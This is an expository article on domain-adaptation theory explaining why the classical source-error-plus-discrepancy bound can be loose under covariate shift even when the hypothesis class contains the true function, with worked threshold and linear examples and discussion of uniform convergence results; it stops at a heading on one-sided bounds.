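# Why worst-case bounds for distribution shift can stay loose when the hypothesis class contains the true function

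## Training on one distribution, testing on another, and the classical bound

Distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning model is used on data distributed differently from its training data. For example, a company may train a spam filter on existing customers' mail and then give it to a new customer, whose mail looks different even though nearly everyone agrees on what counts as spam. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006) used this example to introduce the first rigorous analysis of the problem. They wanted an upper bound on the model's error rate in the new setting that could be computed without labelled data from that setting.

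The inequality from this work, still the standard starting point, bounds the error in the new setting by the error in the old one plus a measure of how far apart the two settings are. It is correct but often too loose to be useful. In some very simple problems, the bound is close to 100 per cent for a model that makes almost no mistakes. This can happen even with unlimited training data, a correct rule that stays the same in both settings, and a set of candidate rules that contains it. The short proof of the inequality shows why the bound can be so loose.

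### The setting

In a task with two possible labels, 0 and 1, each input x, such as a medical scan, has a correct label f(x), where f is the labelling function. The developers have a labelled sample whose inputs come from the source distribution P, but the model will later be used on inputs from the target distribution Q. At best, the developers have unlabelled inputs from Q. For example, a new hospital may have plenty of scans that no radiologist has read yet.

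Training means choosing a function h from a hypothesis class H, the set of functions that the learner may return. H might contain every straight-line boundary in a plane, or every function that a given neural network can compute under some setting of its weights. The usual measure of failure is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The source error, P(h≠f), is the probability that h and f label a source input differently. The target error, Q(h≠f), is the same probability for target inputs, which the developers want to know but cannot measure. The notation works for any two functions, so Q(h≠h′) is the rate at which h and h′ disagree on target inputs. This rate can be estimated without labels, by running both functions on the unlabelled scans and counting the disagreements.

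Two assumptions simplify the problem while still allowing a shift. The first is covariate shift, in which P and Q differ in how often inputs occur, but the label depends on the input in the same way under both. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts this with concept shift, in which the rule linking inputs to labels changes, and warns that naming a shift does not establish that the part assumed to be stable is stable. The second assumption is realizability, which means that the labelling function f belongs to H and is the same under P and Q. If a guarantee is poor under both assumptions, the cause cannot be a changed rule or a class too small to contain f.

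### Guarantees when nothing shifts

The classical shift bound borrows its main idea from a well-tested method in learning theory for the case P = Q. If a function is fixed before the training sample is drawn, the law of large numbers implies that its training error is close to its true error when the sample is large. But a learner chooses h after seeing the sample, so h may fit the sample by luck. Theorists therefore usually prove a stronger property called uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the training error is close to the true error for every function in H simultaneously. The guarantee then covers whichever function the learner returns.

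The sample size needed depends on how rich H is. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in H can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label some sets of three points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four in all sixteen.

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the textbook form. For a class of VC dimension d and a training sample of m examples, with probability at least 1 − η, every h in H satisfies

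true error ≤ training error + √( (4/m) · ( d · ln(2em/d) + ln(4/η) ) ).

With d = 3 and η = 0.05, the term added to make the bound hold for every function at once is about 0.12 for ten thousand examples and about 0.014 for a million. It falls to zero as the number of examples grows.

### The discrepancy and the proof

Under a shift, the training error carries direct information about P only. The classical theory fills the hole with a quantity called the discrepancy:

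disc(P, Q) = sup over h, h′ in H of | Q(h≠h′) − P(h≠h′) |.

Here "sup", the supremum, is the maximum over all pairs of functions in H, or the value the pairs approach if none attains it. Any two functions in H disagree on some region of the input space, and P and Q can assign that region different probabilities. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs, and it lies between zero and one. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the name "discrepancy" and extended the idea from the 0-1 loss to other losses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the HΔH-divergence, which is twice the discrepancy defined here.

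In the realizable case the bound takes three lines. Let h be any function in H, for instance the trained model.

Q(h≠f) = P(h≠f) + ( Q(h≠f) − P(h≠f) )

≤ P(h≠f) + sup over h′ in H of | Q(h≠h′) − P(h≠h′) |

≤ P(h≠f) + disc(P, Q).

The first line is an identity that writes the target error as the source error plus a gap. The second line uses realizability: because f is in H, the gap for h and f is at most the largest gap for h and any member of H. The last line lets h vary as well, which cannot lower the supremum. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that the target error cannot fall below the source error by more than the discrepancy.

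The argument does not depend on how the learner found h. More training data can drive the source error P(h≠f) towards zero, by the uniform convergence result above. But the discrepancy depends only on P, Q and H, so in the limit of unlimited data it is the entire bound.

### A refinement of total variation

The discrepancy replaced a cruder measure, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Ben-David and colleagues begin their 2010 article with a bound based on this distance (their version carries a factor of two) and then identify two faults in it. First, the distance takes in every measurable set, including sets that could not be the error set of any function in H. Second, no procedure can estimate it accurately from finite samples if the distributions may be arbitrary. For example, two samples from the same continuous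 distribution will almost surely have no point in common, so the set of points in the first sample has frequency one in that sample and zero in the other. The distance between the samples is then at its maximum, even though both come from the same distribution.

The discrepancy compares the two distributions only on regions where two members of H disagree, so it never exceeds the total variation distance and can be far smaller. Let P be uniform on the even whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and Q uniform on the odd ones. The total variation distance is one, because no number has positive probability under both. Now let H contain the threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it is at least some cut-off t. Two threshold rules disagree exactly on the numbers between their cut-offs, and in any run of consecutive whole numbers the counts of even and odd numbers differ by at most one. The discrepancy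 is therefore 1/500. A threshold rule that does well on the even numbers must do almost as well on the odd ones, and the classical bound gives a nearly exact guarantee of this. If the bound used total variation instead, it would guarantee nothing.

### When the class may not contain the truth

Ben-David and colleagues did not assume realizability. They allowed a source labelling function f_P and a target labelling function f_Q, and neither had to belong to H. To cover this case they added the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any one function in H achieves. If h* is the function that achieves it, then λ = P(h*≠f_P) + Q(h*≠f_Q). The proof passes through h* by way of the triangle inequality for disagreement rates, which holds because two functions can differ on an input only if at least one of them differs there from any given third function:

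Q(h≠f_Q) ≤ Q(h≠h*) + Q(h*≠f_Q)

≤ P(h≠h*) + disc(P, Q) + Q(h*≠f_Q)

≤ P(h≠f_P) + P(h*≠f_P) + disc(P, Q) + Q(h*≠f_Q)

= P(h≠f_P) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

The 2006 paper stated its theorem with a distance defined over the functions in H, but the proof requires one defined over the regions where pairs of those functions disagree. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) corrected this, and the corrected form is the one now in use.

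A large joint error λ means that no function in H does well on both distributions. Estimating λ requires target labels, which the developers lack, so they usually assume it is small. In the realizable case, f has zero error under both distributions, so λ = 0 and this assumption is unnecessary. The bound then reduces to source error plus discrepancy.

Mansour and colleagues proved a variant, their Theorem 8, that handles the non-realizable terms differently. Let h_P be the best function in H for the source and h_Q the best for the target. Then

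Q(h≠f_Q) ≤ Q(h_Q≠f_Q) + P(h≠h_P) + disc(P, Q) + P(h_P≠h_Q).

The variant can be much tighter than the bound with λ. Suppose that H contains a single function, which errs on 20 per cent of inputs under both distributions. The discrepancy is zero because H has no two functions that could disagree. The variant gives 0.2, which is exact, while the bound with λ includes that error three times and gives 0.6. In other problems the bound with λ is tighter. When f belongs to H, however, it can serve as both h_P and h_Q (the best functions need not be unique, so one may choose it). The first and last terms of the variant then vanish and P(h≠h_P) becomes P(h≠f). This leaves source error plus discrepancy, which is also what the bound with λ gives when H contains f.

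### Two replacements that cost tightness

All the slack in the realizable bound enters between the identity and the final line of the proof. The true gap, Q(h≠f) − P(h≠f), is defined for two specific functions, the model h that the learner returned and the function f that produces the labels. The proof bounds it by the largest gap over all pairs of functions in the hypothesis class.

The discrepancy replaces the unknown true function f with whichever function in H makes the gap largest. Mansour and colleagues justify this on the grounds that f is not known, so the definition has to allow for any member of the class. But the developers know f's value on every training input, so they can rule out any function that gets many of those labels wrong. The supremum still includes such functions. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) calls the discrepancy conservative for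 this reason, since it includes functions that the learner might never consider as candidates for the labelling function.

The proof also replaces the learned function with a worst case. This is odder than the first replacement, because the learned function is known by the time anyone evaluates the bound. The only benefit is convenience, since the discrepancy becomes a single number that applies to every h in H and can be computed before training starts. The proof can instead stop at its middle line, before this step. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does essentially that. Its "disparity discrepancy" fixes one function at the classifier being evaluated and takes the supremum over only the other, partly because searching over one function is easier than searching over two. This definition shows that the two replacements are separate choices,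 each with its own drawback.

Together, the replacements discard the most useful consequence of successful training, which is that a small source error confines the disagreement between h and f to a region with very little weight under P. Regions with substantial weight under P therefore don't contribute to the model's target error, but the discrepancy still includes them. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) attributes the overestimation to taking the supremum over the whole class, including functions that could not perform well on either distribution. The resulting bound can come close to one even when the task is only to find one cut-off on a line.

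The absolute value in the definition also loosens the bound, though by less. It includes pairs of hypotheses that disagree more often on the source than on the target, although only the reverse can hurt performance on the target. The bound still holds if the absolute value is dropped, and both papers by Zhang's group define their newer quantities without it.

The second replacement is avoidable in principle, because the learned function is fully known. The labelling function, however, is known only through its values on source inputs. Several functions in H may match all of those values and still disagree with one another on the target, so some worst-case reasoning over these functions seems hard to avoid.

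### Why the bound caught on

For all this slack, the bound had an attraction that its rivals lacked: apart from λ, its terms are things developers can estimate from data they have. The source error comes from labelled source data. The discrepancy needs only unlabelled inputs from both sides, and when H has finite VC dimension the discrepancy between two samples converges to the discrepancy between the distributions. (Convergence to the true value is no help when the true value is itself large.)

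The sample discrepancy can be computed by pooling equal numbers of source and target inputs, ignoring their original labels, and finding the region that best separates the two groups, among the disagreement regions of H and their complements. If the best region misclassifies a fraction e of the pool, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e. It ranges from zero, when no region separates the groups better than chance (e = 1/2), to one, when some region separates them perfectly (e = 0). Finding the best region is computationally hard in general, and for linear classifiers even approximating the smallest possible error is NP-hard. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Such a classifier may make more errors than the best one, so the estimate can be too low, and they acknowledged that it does not yield a valid upper bound on the target error.

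Their 2006 experiment applied the quantity to a program that labels words by part of speech, trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. The estimated distance was 1.796 out of a maximum of 2, equivalent to a discrepancy of about 0.90, and the tagger's error on the abstracts was 25.3 per cent. A representation designed to align the two kinds of text cut the distance by nearly nine tenths, to 0.211, and the error by about a seventh, to 21.6 per cent. A random projection of the features gave a similarly low distance, 0.223, but it destroyed the information needed for tagging, and the error rose to 56.1 per cent.

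The numbers do not test the theorem strictly, since the tagger chooses among many labels and the theorem concerns two. They do fit the way people came to use the bound, as a guide to design. People used it to favor representations in which the training error is low and the two distributions are hard to tell apart, and many methods, including domain-adversarial training, aim directly for such representations. In the 2010 experiments on product reviews by Ben-David and colleagues, the distance term alone was well above one half for some pairs of product types, and they wrote that their plots of the bound were not meant as numerical proxies for the true error.

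A bound is loose when it is much larger than the quantity it bounds. It is vacuous when it is no better than what we know without data, such as that an error rate cannot exceed one. With two labels, a bound above one half is of little practical use, because tossing a coin achieves an error rate of one half.

"Loose" and "tight" describe the bound, not the model. If one analyst proves that a trained classifier's target error is at most 0.98, and another uses a finer argument to prove that it is at most 0.02, the classifier makes the same mistakes in either case. A loose bound also doesn't imply that the classifier is good, since a bound of 0.98 holds both for a classifier that errs on 1% of target inputs and for one that errs on 90%.

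## Worked examples: a bound near one, a learner with almost no error

The gap between the classical bound and a learner's actual error is easiest to see in problems small enough to solve by hand. Most of the known examples come from papers that propose a replacement for the discrepancy, so they were chosen to show its weaknesses. The calculations are still correct, and in some of the same examples, if the source and target distributions are swapped, a large discrepancy correctly indicates a risk of high error.

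### A narrow source and a wide target

The simplest example comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on localized discrepancy. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true function f labels a number 1 if it is at least 1/2. The hypothesis class H contains every threshold rule, with its cut-off anywhere on the line, and each rule's complement, which swaps the two labels. The target distribution Q is uniform from 0 to 1. The source distribution P is uniform on a narrow window around the true cut-off, from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε. (One sentence of their text reverses "source" and "target", but their formulas fit this arrangement.) With ε = 0.05, all the training inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

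The learner puts its cut-off in the gap between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so it misclassifies only the numbers between its cut-off and 1/2. With 200 training examples, this gap contains on average just under 1 per cent of the source distribution, so the expected source error is below 0.01. An interval of length s inside the window has probability s/(2ε) under P and s under Q, so a source error of r means a target error of 2εr. Here 2ε = 0.1, so the expected target error is below 0.001.

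The classical bound depends on the discrepancy between P and Q. Two functions in H disagree on an interval or, if one is a complement, on everything outside an interval. The interval on which P and Q differ most is the window, which has probability 1 under P and 2ε under Q. The discrepancy is therefore 1 − 2ε, or 0.9. A rule with source error 0.01 has a bound of 0.91 on its target error, but its true target error is 0.001. As the window shrinks, the discrepancy approaches one and the target error approaches zero.

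The threshold rule with cut-off 0.45 and the complement of the rule with cut-off 0.55 are one pair that attains the 0.9. Both label every training input 1, but they disagree everywhere outside the window, where 90 per cent of the target distribution lies. Each has a source error of 1/2 and so mislabels about 100 of the 200 training examples, which means no learner that uses the labels would return either one.

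Partial fixes to the definition do not help much. Dropping the absolute value changes nothing, because this pair disagrees more often on the target than on the source. The disparity discrepancy, which fixes one function at the trained classifier, roughly halves the value. Even if the trained classifier is f itself, the supremum over the other function is 1/2 − ε, or 0.45, and the function that reaches it again gets half the training labels wrong.

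### The same shift reversed

If we exchange the two distributions, the training inputs cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and the target inputs all fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The discrepancy is still 0.9, because the absolute difference between two probabilities is the same in either order. But a source error of r now means a target error of 10r, up to a maximum of 1/2 once the cut-off falls outside the target interval.

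A source error of 0.01 therefore gives a target error of 0.1, a hundred times the target error in the easy direction. To get the target error down to 0.001, the learner needs about 20,000 training examples instead of the 200 it needs in the easy direction. The classical bound is 0.91 in both directions, but one-way measures differ between them. The localized discrepancy is zero in the easy direction and positive in the hard one. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) uses the transfer modulus, the largest target error compatible with a source error of r, which is r/10 in the easy direction and 10r in the hard one.

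The discrepancy of 0.9 also comes from a less absurd pair of rules in this direction, the threshold rules with cut-offs 0.45 and 0.55. They disagree on a tenth of the source inputs and on every target input, and each has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 1/2. With 20 training examples, there is a 12 per cent chance that none falls between the cut-offs, in which case both rules fit the data perfectly. With 200 examples, the chance is below one in a billion. Some pessimism is therefore reasonable with 20 examples and hardly any with 200, but the discrepancy is the same in both cases.

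### A source twice as wide as the target

The bound can fail even when the two distributions are more alike. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, take P uniform from 0 to 2 and Q uniform from 0 to 1, with the true cut-off again at 1/2. Their class contains only threshold rules, without their complements.

Every interval of the line has at most twice as much probability under Q as under P, so the target error of any rule the learner returns is at most twice its source error. Their general theorem then implies that with n source examples the target error falls like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, the same rate as with n labelled target examples.

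The discrepancy is 1/2, attained by the rules with cut-offs 0 and 1, which disagree on all of the target distribution and half of the source. Each rule has a source error of 1/4, so it would misclassify about 50 of 200 training examples. A rule with source error 0.01 has a target error of at most 0.02, but the classical bound is 0.51.

Hanneke and Kpotufe actually work with a smaller quantity, which compares each function with f instead of comparing all pairs:

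sup over h in H of | Q(h≠f) − P(h≠f) |.

Its value here is 1/4, attained by the cut-offs 0 and 1, each of which errs on half of the target and a quarter of the source. (A cut-off of 2 also gives 1/4, with the larger error on the source.) The paper gives 1/2 as the cut-off that attains it, apparently by mistake, since the rule with cut-off 1/2 is f itself and gives a difference of zero. So even if one of the two functions is the truth, a term of 1/4 remains however much data there is. The quantity also depends on the true cut-off, and rises towards 1/2 as that cut-off moves towards 0, although learning is no harder.

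Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) explain the pattern in a later paper, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*. Two distributions can assign very different probabilities to large regions of the input space while both put enough probability near the decision boundary to locate it. The discrepancy is a difference between probabilities, so large regions dominate it. A well-trained classifier makes its mistakes in a small region next to the boundary, where the relevant quantity is the ratio of the two probabilities.

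### A small discrepancy and a hard shift

If the ratio near the boundary is what counts, a shift with a small discrepancy could still be hard. Another example in Hanneke and Kpotufe's paper on target data confirms this. Let the inputs run from −1 to 1, with the true cut-off at 0 and the target uniform. To the left of 0 the source is identical to the target. To the right, its density at distance t from the boundary is t, so it thins out to nothing at the boundary itself. (Their general version has a density proportional to a power of t.)

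A rule with its cut-off at t > 0 has source error t²/2 and target error t/2, so a source error of r can come with a target error of √(r/2). For instance, a source error of 0.02 allows a target error of 0.1, and a source error of 0.0002 still allows 0.01. If the source and target are swapped, the target error never exceeds the source error. The discrepancy is only 1/8 in both directions.

For these shifts, the discrepancy is a poor guide even to which one is harder:

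| Source and target | Discrepancy | Largest source error that guarantees a target error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow window to full range | 0.9 | 10% |
| Full range to narrow window | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Source twice as wide as target | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Source thin near the boundary | 0.125 | 0.02% |
| Target thin near the boundary | 0.125 | 1% |

The shift that requires the most accurate training has one of the two smallest discrepancies, and the shift that requires the least accurate training has one of the two largest. This misranking is a more serious fault than looseness, because someone could still use a loose bound to choose between two sources of training data if it ranked them correctly.

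Transfer is also asymmetric outside constructed examples. Zhang and colleagues cite domain-adaptation experiments in which the difficulty changed significantly when the two distributions switched roles. In a rather different setting, *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) estimates how training a language model on each task in an instruction-tuning mixture affects the others. For one pair of tasks, the effects in the two directions differed by about 8 percentage points on Qwen3-32B, with an interval of 5.7 to 10.5. Those tasks differ in more than their inputs, so the result is not an instance of covariate shift, but it is another reason to doubt that a symmetric measure can describe transfer.

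### A square and a line inside it

A threshold rule has one adjustable number, its cut-off. A straight boundary in the plane has both a position and a tilt, and the source data may determine one but not the other. In a second example from Zhang and colleagues, P is uniform on a unit square, and Q is uniform on the horizontal segment that crosses the square at mid-height. The class H contains all linear classifiers, and f labels the right half of the square 1 and the left half 0.

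The discrepancy is one. To see this, take two classifiers that assign label 1 to everything above a horizontal boundary, with one boundary just above the segment and the other just below it. They disagree only on the thin strip between the boundaries, which contains the whole target distribution and almost none of the source. But both classifiers separate top from bottom, while the true function separates left from right, so each has a source error of 1/2.

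A learner with a small source error also has a small error on the segment. If its source error is below about 0.2, its boundary must cross both the top and the bottom edge of the square. The source error is then the horizontal distance between the learned and true boundaries, averaged over all heights, and the target error is that distance at mid-height. Because both boundaries are straight lines, the average is never smaller than the mid-height distance, so the target error is at most the source error. A classifier that errs on 1 per cent of the square therefore errs on at most 1 per cent of the segment, but the classical bound on its target error is 1.01, which is vacuous.

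In the reverse direction, the learner trains on the segment and is tested on the square. The training labels change at the midpoint of the segment, so the learner can work out where the boundary crosses it, but not how the boundary is tilted. Every line through the centre except the horizontal one can reproduce all the training labels.

The discrepancy is still one, but now the functions that produce it fit the source data. Two nearly horizontal lines through the centre, tilted slightly in opposite directions, both have zero source error. One assigns label 1 to almost all of the upper half of the square and the other to almost all of the lower half, so they disagree nearly everywhere. If the truth might be either of them, any classifier has a target error of about 1/2 or more in at least one of the two cases (an instance of a general lower bound). More data from the segment would not help.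 Zhao makes the general point that making the two input distributions look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information.

A support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, would still return the vertical line and make almost no errors for this f. But it would return the same line if the true boundary were nearly horizontal, because the training labels would be identical. It would succeed here because its preference for wide margins happened to match the truth, and the source data could not confirm that match.

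### How far such examples reach

The narrow window, the wider source and the square are each enough to refute the claim that a large discrepancy implies poor transfer even when H contains the true function. We can't infer from them how common such cases are. Their distributions are mostly uniform and their classes have one or two parameters, so it is easy to work out what a small source error implies about the target. This is not easy for a neural network with millions of parameters, and we can only find out which of these examples the network resembles by measuring.

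How loose the bound is also depends on which cases an example treats as possible. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) considers threshold rules with cut-offs between −1 and 1 and a target that is uniform on the same range. The source is uniform from −2 to 2, except for a gap between −1/2 and 1/2 that contains no training inputs. If the true cut-off lies in the gap, the learner cannot locate it. Placing its own cut-off in the middle of the gap gives the learner the lowest possible worst-case target error, 1/4. The discrepancy is 2/3, so much of the classical bound is unnecessary here, but not all of it.

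Dong and colleagues average over a probability distribution of possible truths instead of using the worst case, which they argue puts too much weight on hard but rare problems. If the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, it falls outside the gap half the time, and the best learner's average error is about 0.06. The figures 0.67, 0.25 and 0.06 all describe the same source, target and class, but only the average requires someone to assume which truths are likely.

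In another example from Dong and colleagues, the source lies on one vertical line segment and the target on a parallel one. The possible boundaries all pass through the middle of the source segment at different tilts, so the source labels reveal which side is which but not the tilt, much as in the reversed square problem. The discrepancy is again one. But they also assume that the true boundary always passes through the middle of the target segment. The learner can therefore use unlabelled target inputs to locate the boundary, and with enough of them its error falls to zero. Realizability and covariate shift hold in both problems, but only this one has a known link between where the target inputs lie and how to label them, which the discrepancy cannot account for.

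## Why more data does not shrink the measured discrepancy

The previous examples specified P and Q exactly, so the discrepancy followed from a formula. In practice, developers have to estimate it from samples. Whether an estimate near one falls as the samples grow depends on how rich the hypothesis class is relative to the samples. With a small class, the estimate soon settles at the true discrepancy, which may itself be large. If the class can fit any labels on all the available inputs, the estimate is exactly one, even when the source and target distributions are the same.

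### Small classes

Suppose the developers have n inputs from each side. Write P̂ for the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each input in the source sample, and Q̂ for the same thing on the target sample. The sample discrepancy is then disc(P̂, Q̂). Mansour and colleagues used the fact that the discrepancy obeys the triangle inequality to control the error of this estimate. Applied in both directions, their argument gives

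| disc(P̂, Q̂) − disc(P, Q) | ≤ disc(P, P̂) + disc(Q, Q̂).

Each term on the right compares a distribution with a sample from it, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to the regions where two members of H disagree. If H has VC dimension d, the class of these regions has VC dimension at most a constant multiple of d, so each term is of order √(d log n / n). Mansour and colleagues treat d as a constant and give the rate as √(log n / n).

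As the sample grows, the estimate converges to disc(P, Q), which is positive whenever H can distinguish P from Q. The table compares the narrow-window problem from the previous section, which has a true discrepancy of 0.9, with a problem that has no shift. Both use threshold rules.

| Inputs in each sample | Narrow window to full range: typical sample discrepancy | No shift: average sample discrepancy |
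|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 ± 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9000 ± 0.0003 | 0.0018 |

In the middle column, extra data only makes the figures more precise. With a million examples, the learner's expected target error is below two in ten million, but the classical bound is still 0.9. The discrepancy uses no labels, so a larger labelled sample cannot lower it.

### Classes that can fit any labels

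The calculation above requires n to be much larger than d, a condition that modern neural networks often don't meet. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) describes experiments published in 2017 in which typical networks memorized random labels on a data set as large as the one they were designed for.

Suppose H can realize every labelling of the 2n pooled inputs. Then it contains a function h that labels all of them 1, and another, h′, that labels the n source inputs 1 and the n target inputs 0. These two functions agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the sample discrepancy is one, even if P and Q are identical.

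Linear classifiers are enough to produce this. Let the inputs have D coordinates, and let H contain every linear classifier through the origin, which labels x by the sign of w·x for some weight vector w. Stack the pooled inputs as the rows of a matrix Z with 2n rows. If n is at most D/2 and the inputs come from a continuous distribution over the whole space, the rows are linearly independent with probability one. For any list s of 2n signs, the weight vector

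w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹s

then satisfies Zw = s, so the classifier assigns each input exactly the sign requested. With D = 1,000 and 500 inputs on each side, all 1,000 drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, the true discrepancy is zero and the sample discrepancy is one. Going from 50 inputs a side to 500 changes nothing. Well beyond D/2 the small-class rate takes over, but slowly. With a million inputs a side, √(d log n / n) is still about 0.12 before any constants.

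Admitting only interpolators, the functions that fit every training label, doesn't help here. If the first n signs in s are the true training labels, the other n can still be chosen freely. One choice gives an interpolator that labels every target input 1, and another gives one that labels every target input 0. Even if one member of the pair has to be the true function f, the other can be an interpolator in H that gets every label in the target sample wrong.

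Let h′ be that last function, as given by the formula above, with P = Q. It matches f on the source sample and is the opposite of f on the target sample, but its error rate on new inputs is one half on average. This is because exchanging the two samples reverses the sign of its weights, which turns an error rate of e on new inputs into 1 − e, and both orders are equally likely. The function is wrong on the whole target sample only because the supremum is taken after the target inputs are known.

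If developers knew that P = Q, they could set the discrepancy to zero, and the bound would reduce to the error on the whole source distribution. However, they know only the training error. When n = D/2, the VC guarantee given earlier for the unshifted case adds more than 2.8 to the training error, so the bound is still vacuous.

None of this proves that the bound is too pessimistic. Learning at n = D/2 is hard when the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Suppose a simple rule multiplies each training input by its label of +1 or −1 and uses the sum as its weights. It would still misclassify about a third of new inputs. Showing a gap between the bound and the actual error requires a learner that makes almost no errors even though the class can fit any labels.

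### A learner that succeeds anyway

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed such a learner in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, and most later work on the question responds to that paper. They asked whether any uniform convergence argument could explain why models with far more parameters than training examples do well on new data. Their training and test data come from one distribution, so they did not study distribution shift.

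In the linear construction, each input has K signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where K is small and D is very large. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise part is Gaussian and independent of the label, with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier can ignore the noise coordinates and make no errors, so the true function belongs to the class.

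The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes a gradient step for each example, which amounts to the adding-up rule just described. The resulting signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its example's label.

The score y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and its size on different inputs explains the whole result:

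- On any input, the signal contributes 4 to the score.
- On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 new inputs in 100,000.
- On a training input, the noise part also meets its own copy inside the weights. This adds about 32, for a total score of about 36.

Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise part in the training set and keep the signals and labels the same. The score on this noise-negated set is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every prediction wrong. The noise-negated set is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

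A defender of uniform convergence could reply that the class was simply too large, and that a smaller one, fitted to the learner, would give a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore defined the tightest bound of this kind. Choose any collection 𝒮 of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and keep only the functions that the learner returns on sets in 𝒮. The bound is

sup over S in 𝒮 and over the functions h kept, of | true error of h − error of h on S |,

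for whichever choice of 𝒮 makes it smallest. No uniform convergence argument can use a smaller class, because this one contains nothing except what the learner produces on typical data.

Their Theorem 3.1 holds for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4 when D is at least of order n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most ε. The tightest bound is still at least 1 − ε.

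The proof starts with a training set drawn at random. This set lies outside 𝒮 with probability at most 1/4, and so does its noise-negated version, which has the same distribution. With high probability, the learned function has a true error below ε and misclassifies the whole noise-negated set. The probabilities of failure add up to less than one, so for at least one training set, both versions lie in 𝒮 and the learned function has both properties. That function has a true error near zero but an error of one on the noise-negated set, which is also a member of 𝒮.

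We cannot exclude the bad sets from 𝒮, because every training set is the bad set for its own noise-negated version and the same 𝒮 must work for all the functions.

### The bad set as a test sample

The result matters for distribution shift because the noise-negated set is also a possible test sample. Take a source sample S and an independent target sample T, both from Nagarajan and Kolter's distribution, so that P = Q. Let T′ be the noise-negated version of T. T′ is an ordinary training set, and the function h′ learned from it has a tiny true error. Yet h′ misclassifies every input in T. It makes almost no mistakes on S, and none if D is a large enough multiple of n log n. In that case, h′ and the true function agree on all of S and disagree on all of T, so the sample discrepancy is again one.

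The linear-algebra argument already gave this value for the class of all linear classifiers. But here the class needs to contain only the true function and functions that the learner returns on typical data, all of which are nearly perfect. Excluding functions that fit the source labels badly would not remove h′. Limiting the size of the weights would not remove it either, because h′ is learned from a training set with the same distribution as S and so has weights of the same typical size.

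Here the true discrepancy is zero and the estimate is wrong by the largest possible amount, whereas in the narrow-window problem the distributions had a true discrepancy of 0.9 and the samples measured it accurately. Both problems may occur together in a real application with a large network, and developers cannot tell from a measured value near one which of them they have.

### Trained networks

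The linear learner is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the usual way. Their inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on n examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and stopped once it classified 99 per cent of them correctly with a margin of 10. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

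They built the bad set by moving every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switching its label. Since each class is uniform on its sphere, the new set has the same distribution as the old one. The trained network misclassified all of it, even at about 60,000 points. Plots showed the decision boundary bending around individual training points. The linear construction had dedicated noise coordinates and fewer examples than input dimensions. This setting has neither, so the effect does not depend on them. However, these measurements on trained networks do not prove that training must produce the effect.

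Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. These fluctuations would hardly affect the error on new inputs but would ruin a worst-case comparison.

They also measured how published bounds change with the amount of data, n, using networks with five layers of 1,024 units and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell like n^−0.43, while two well-known bounds that depend on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, a sixteenfold increase in data cuts the test error by about 70 per cent but increases the bounds more than sixfold.

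Such bounds divide by √n, but they still grew with n because they also multiply by the distance the weights moved from their starting values, which grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and by a product of layer norms, which grew in proportion to n. These growth rates are for training with one example per step, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The MNIST result counts against particular formulas, and a different formula might avoid the growth. Only the theorem and the sphere experiment rule out every two-sided bound, each in its own setting.

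### One-sided bounds

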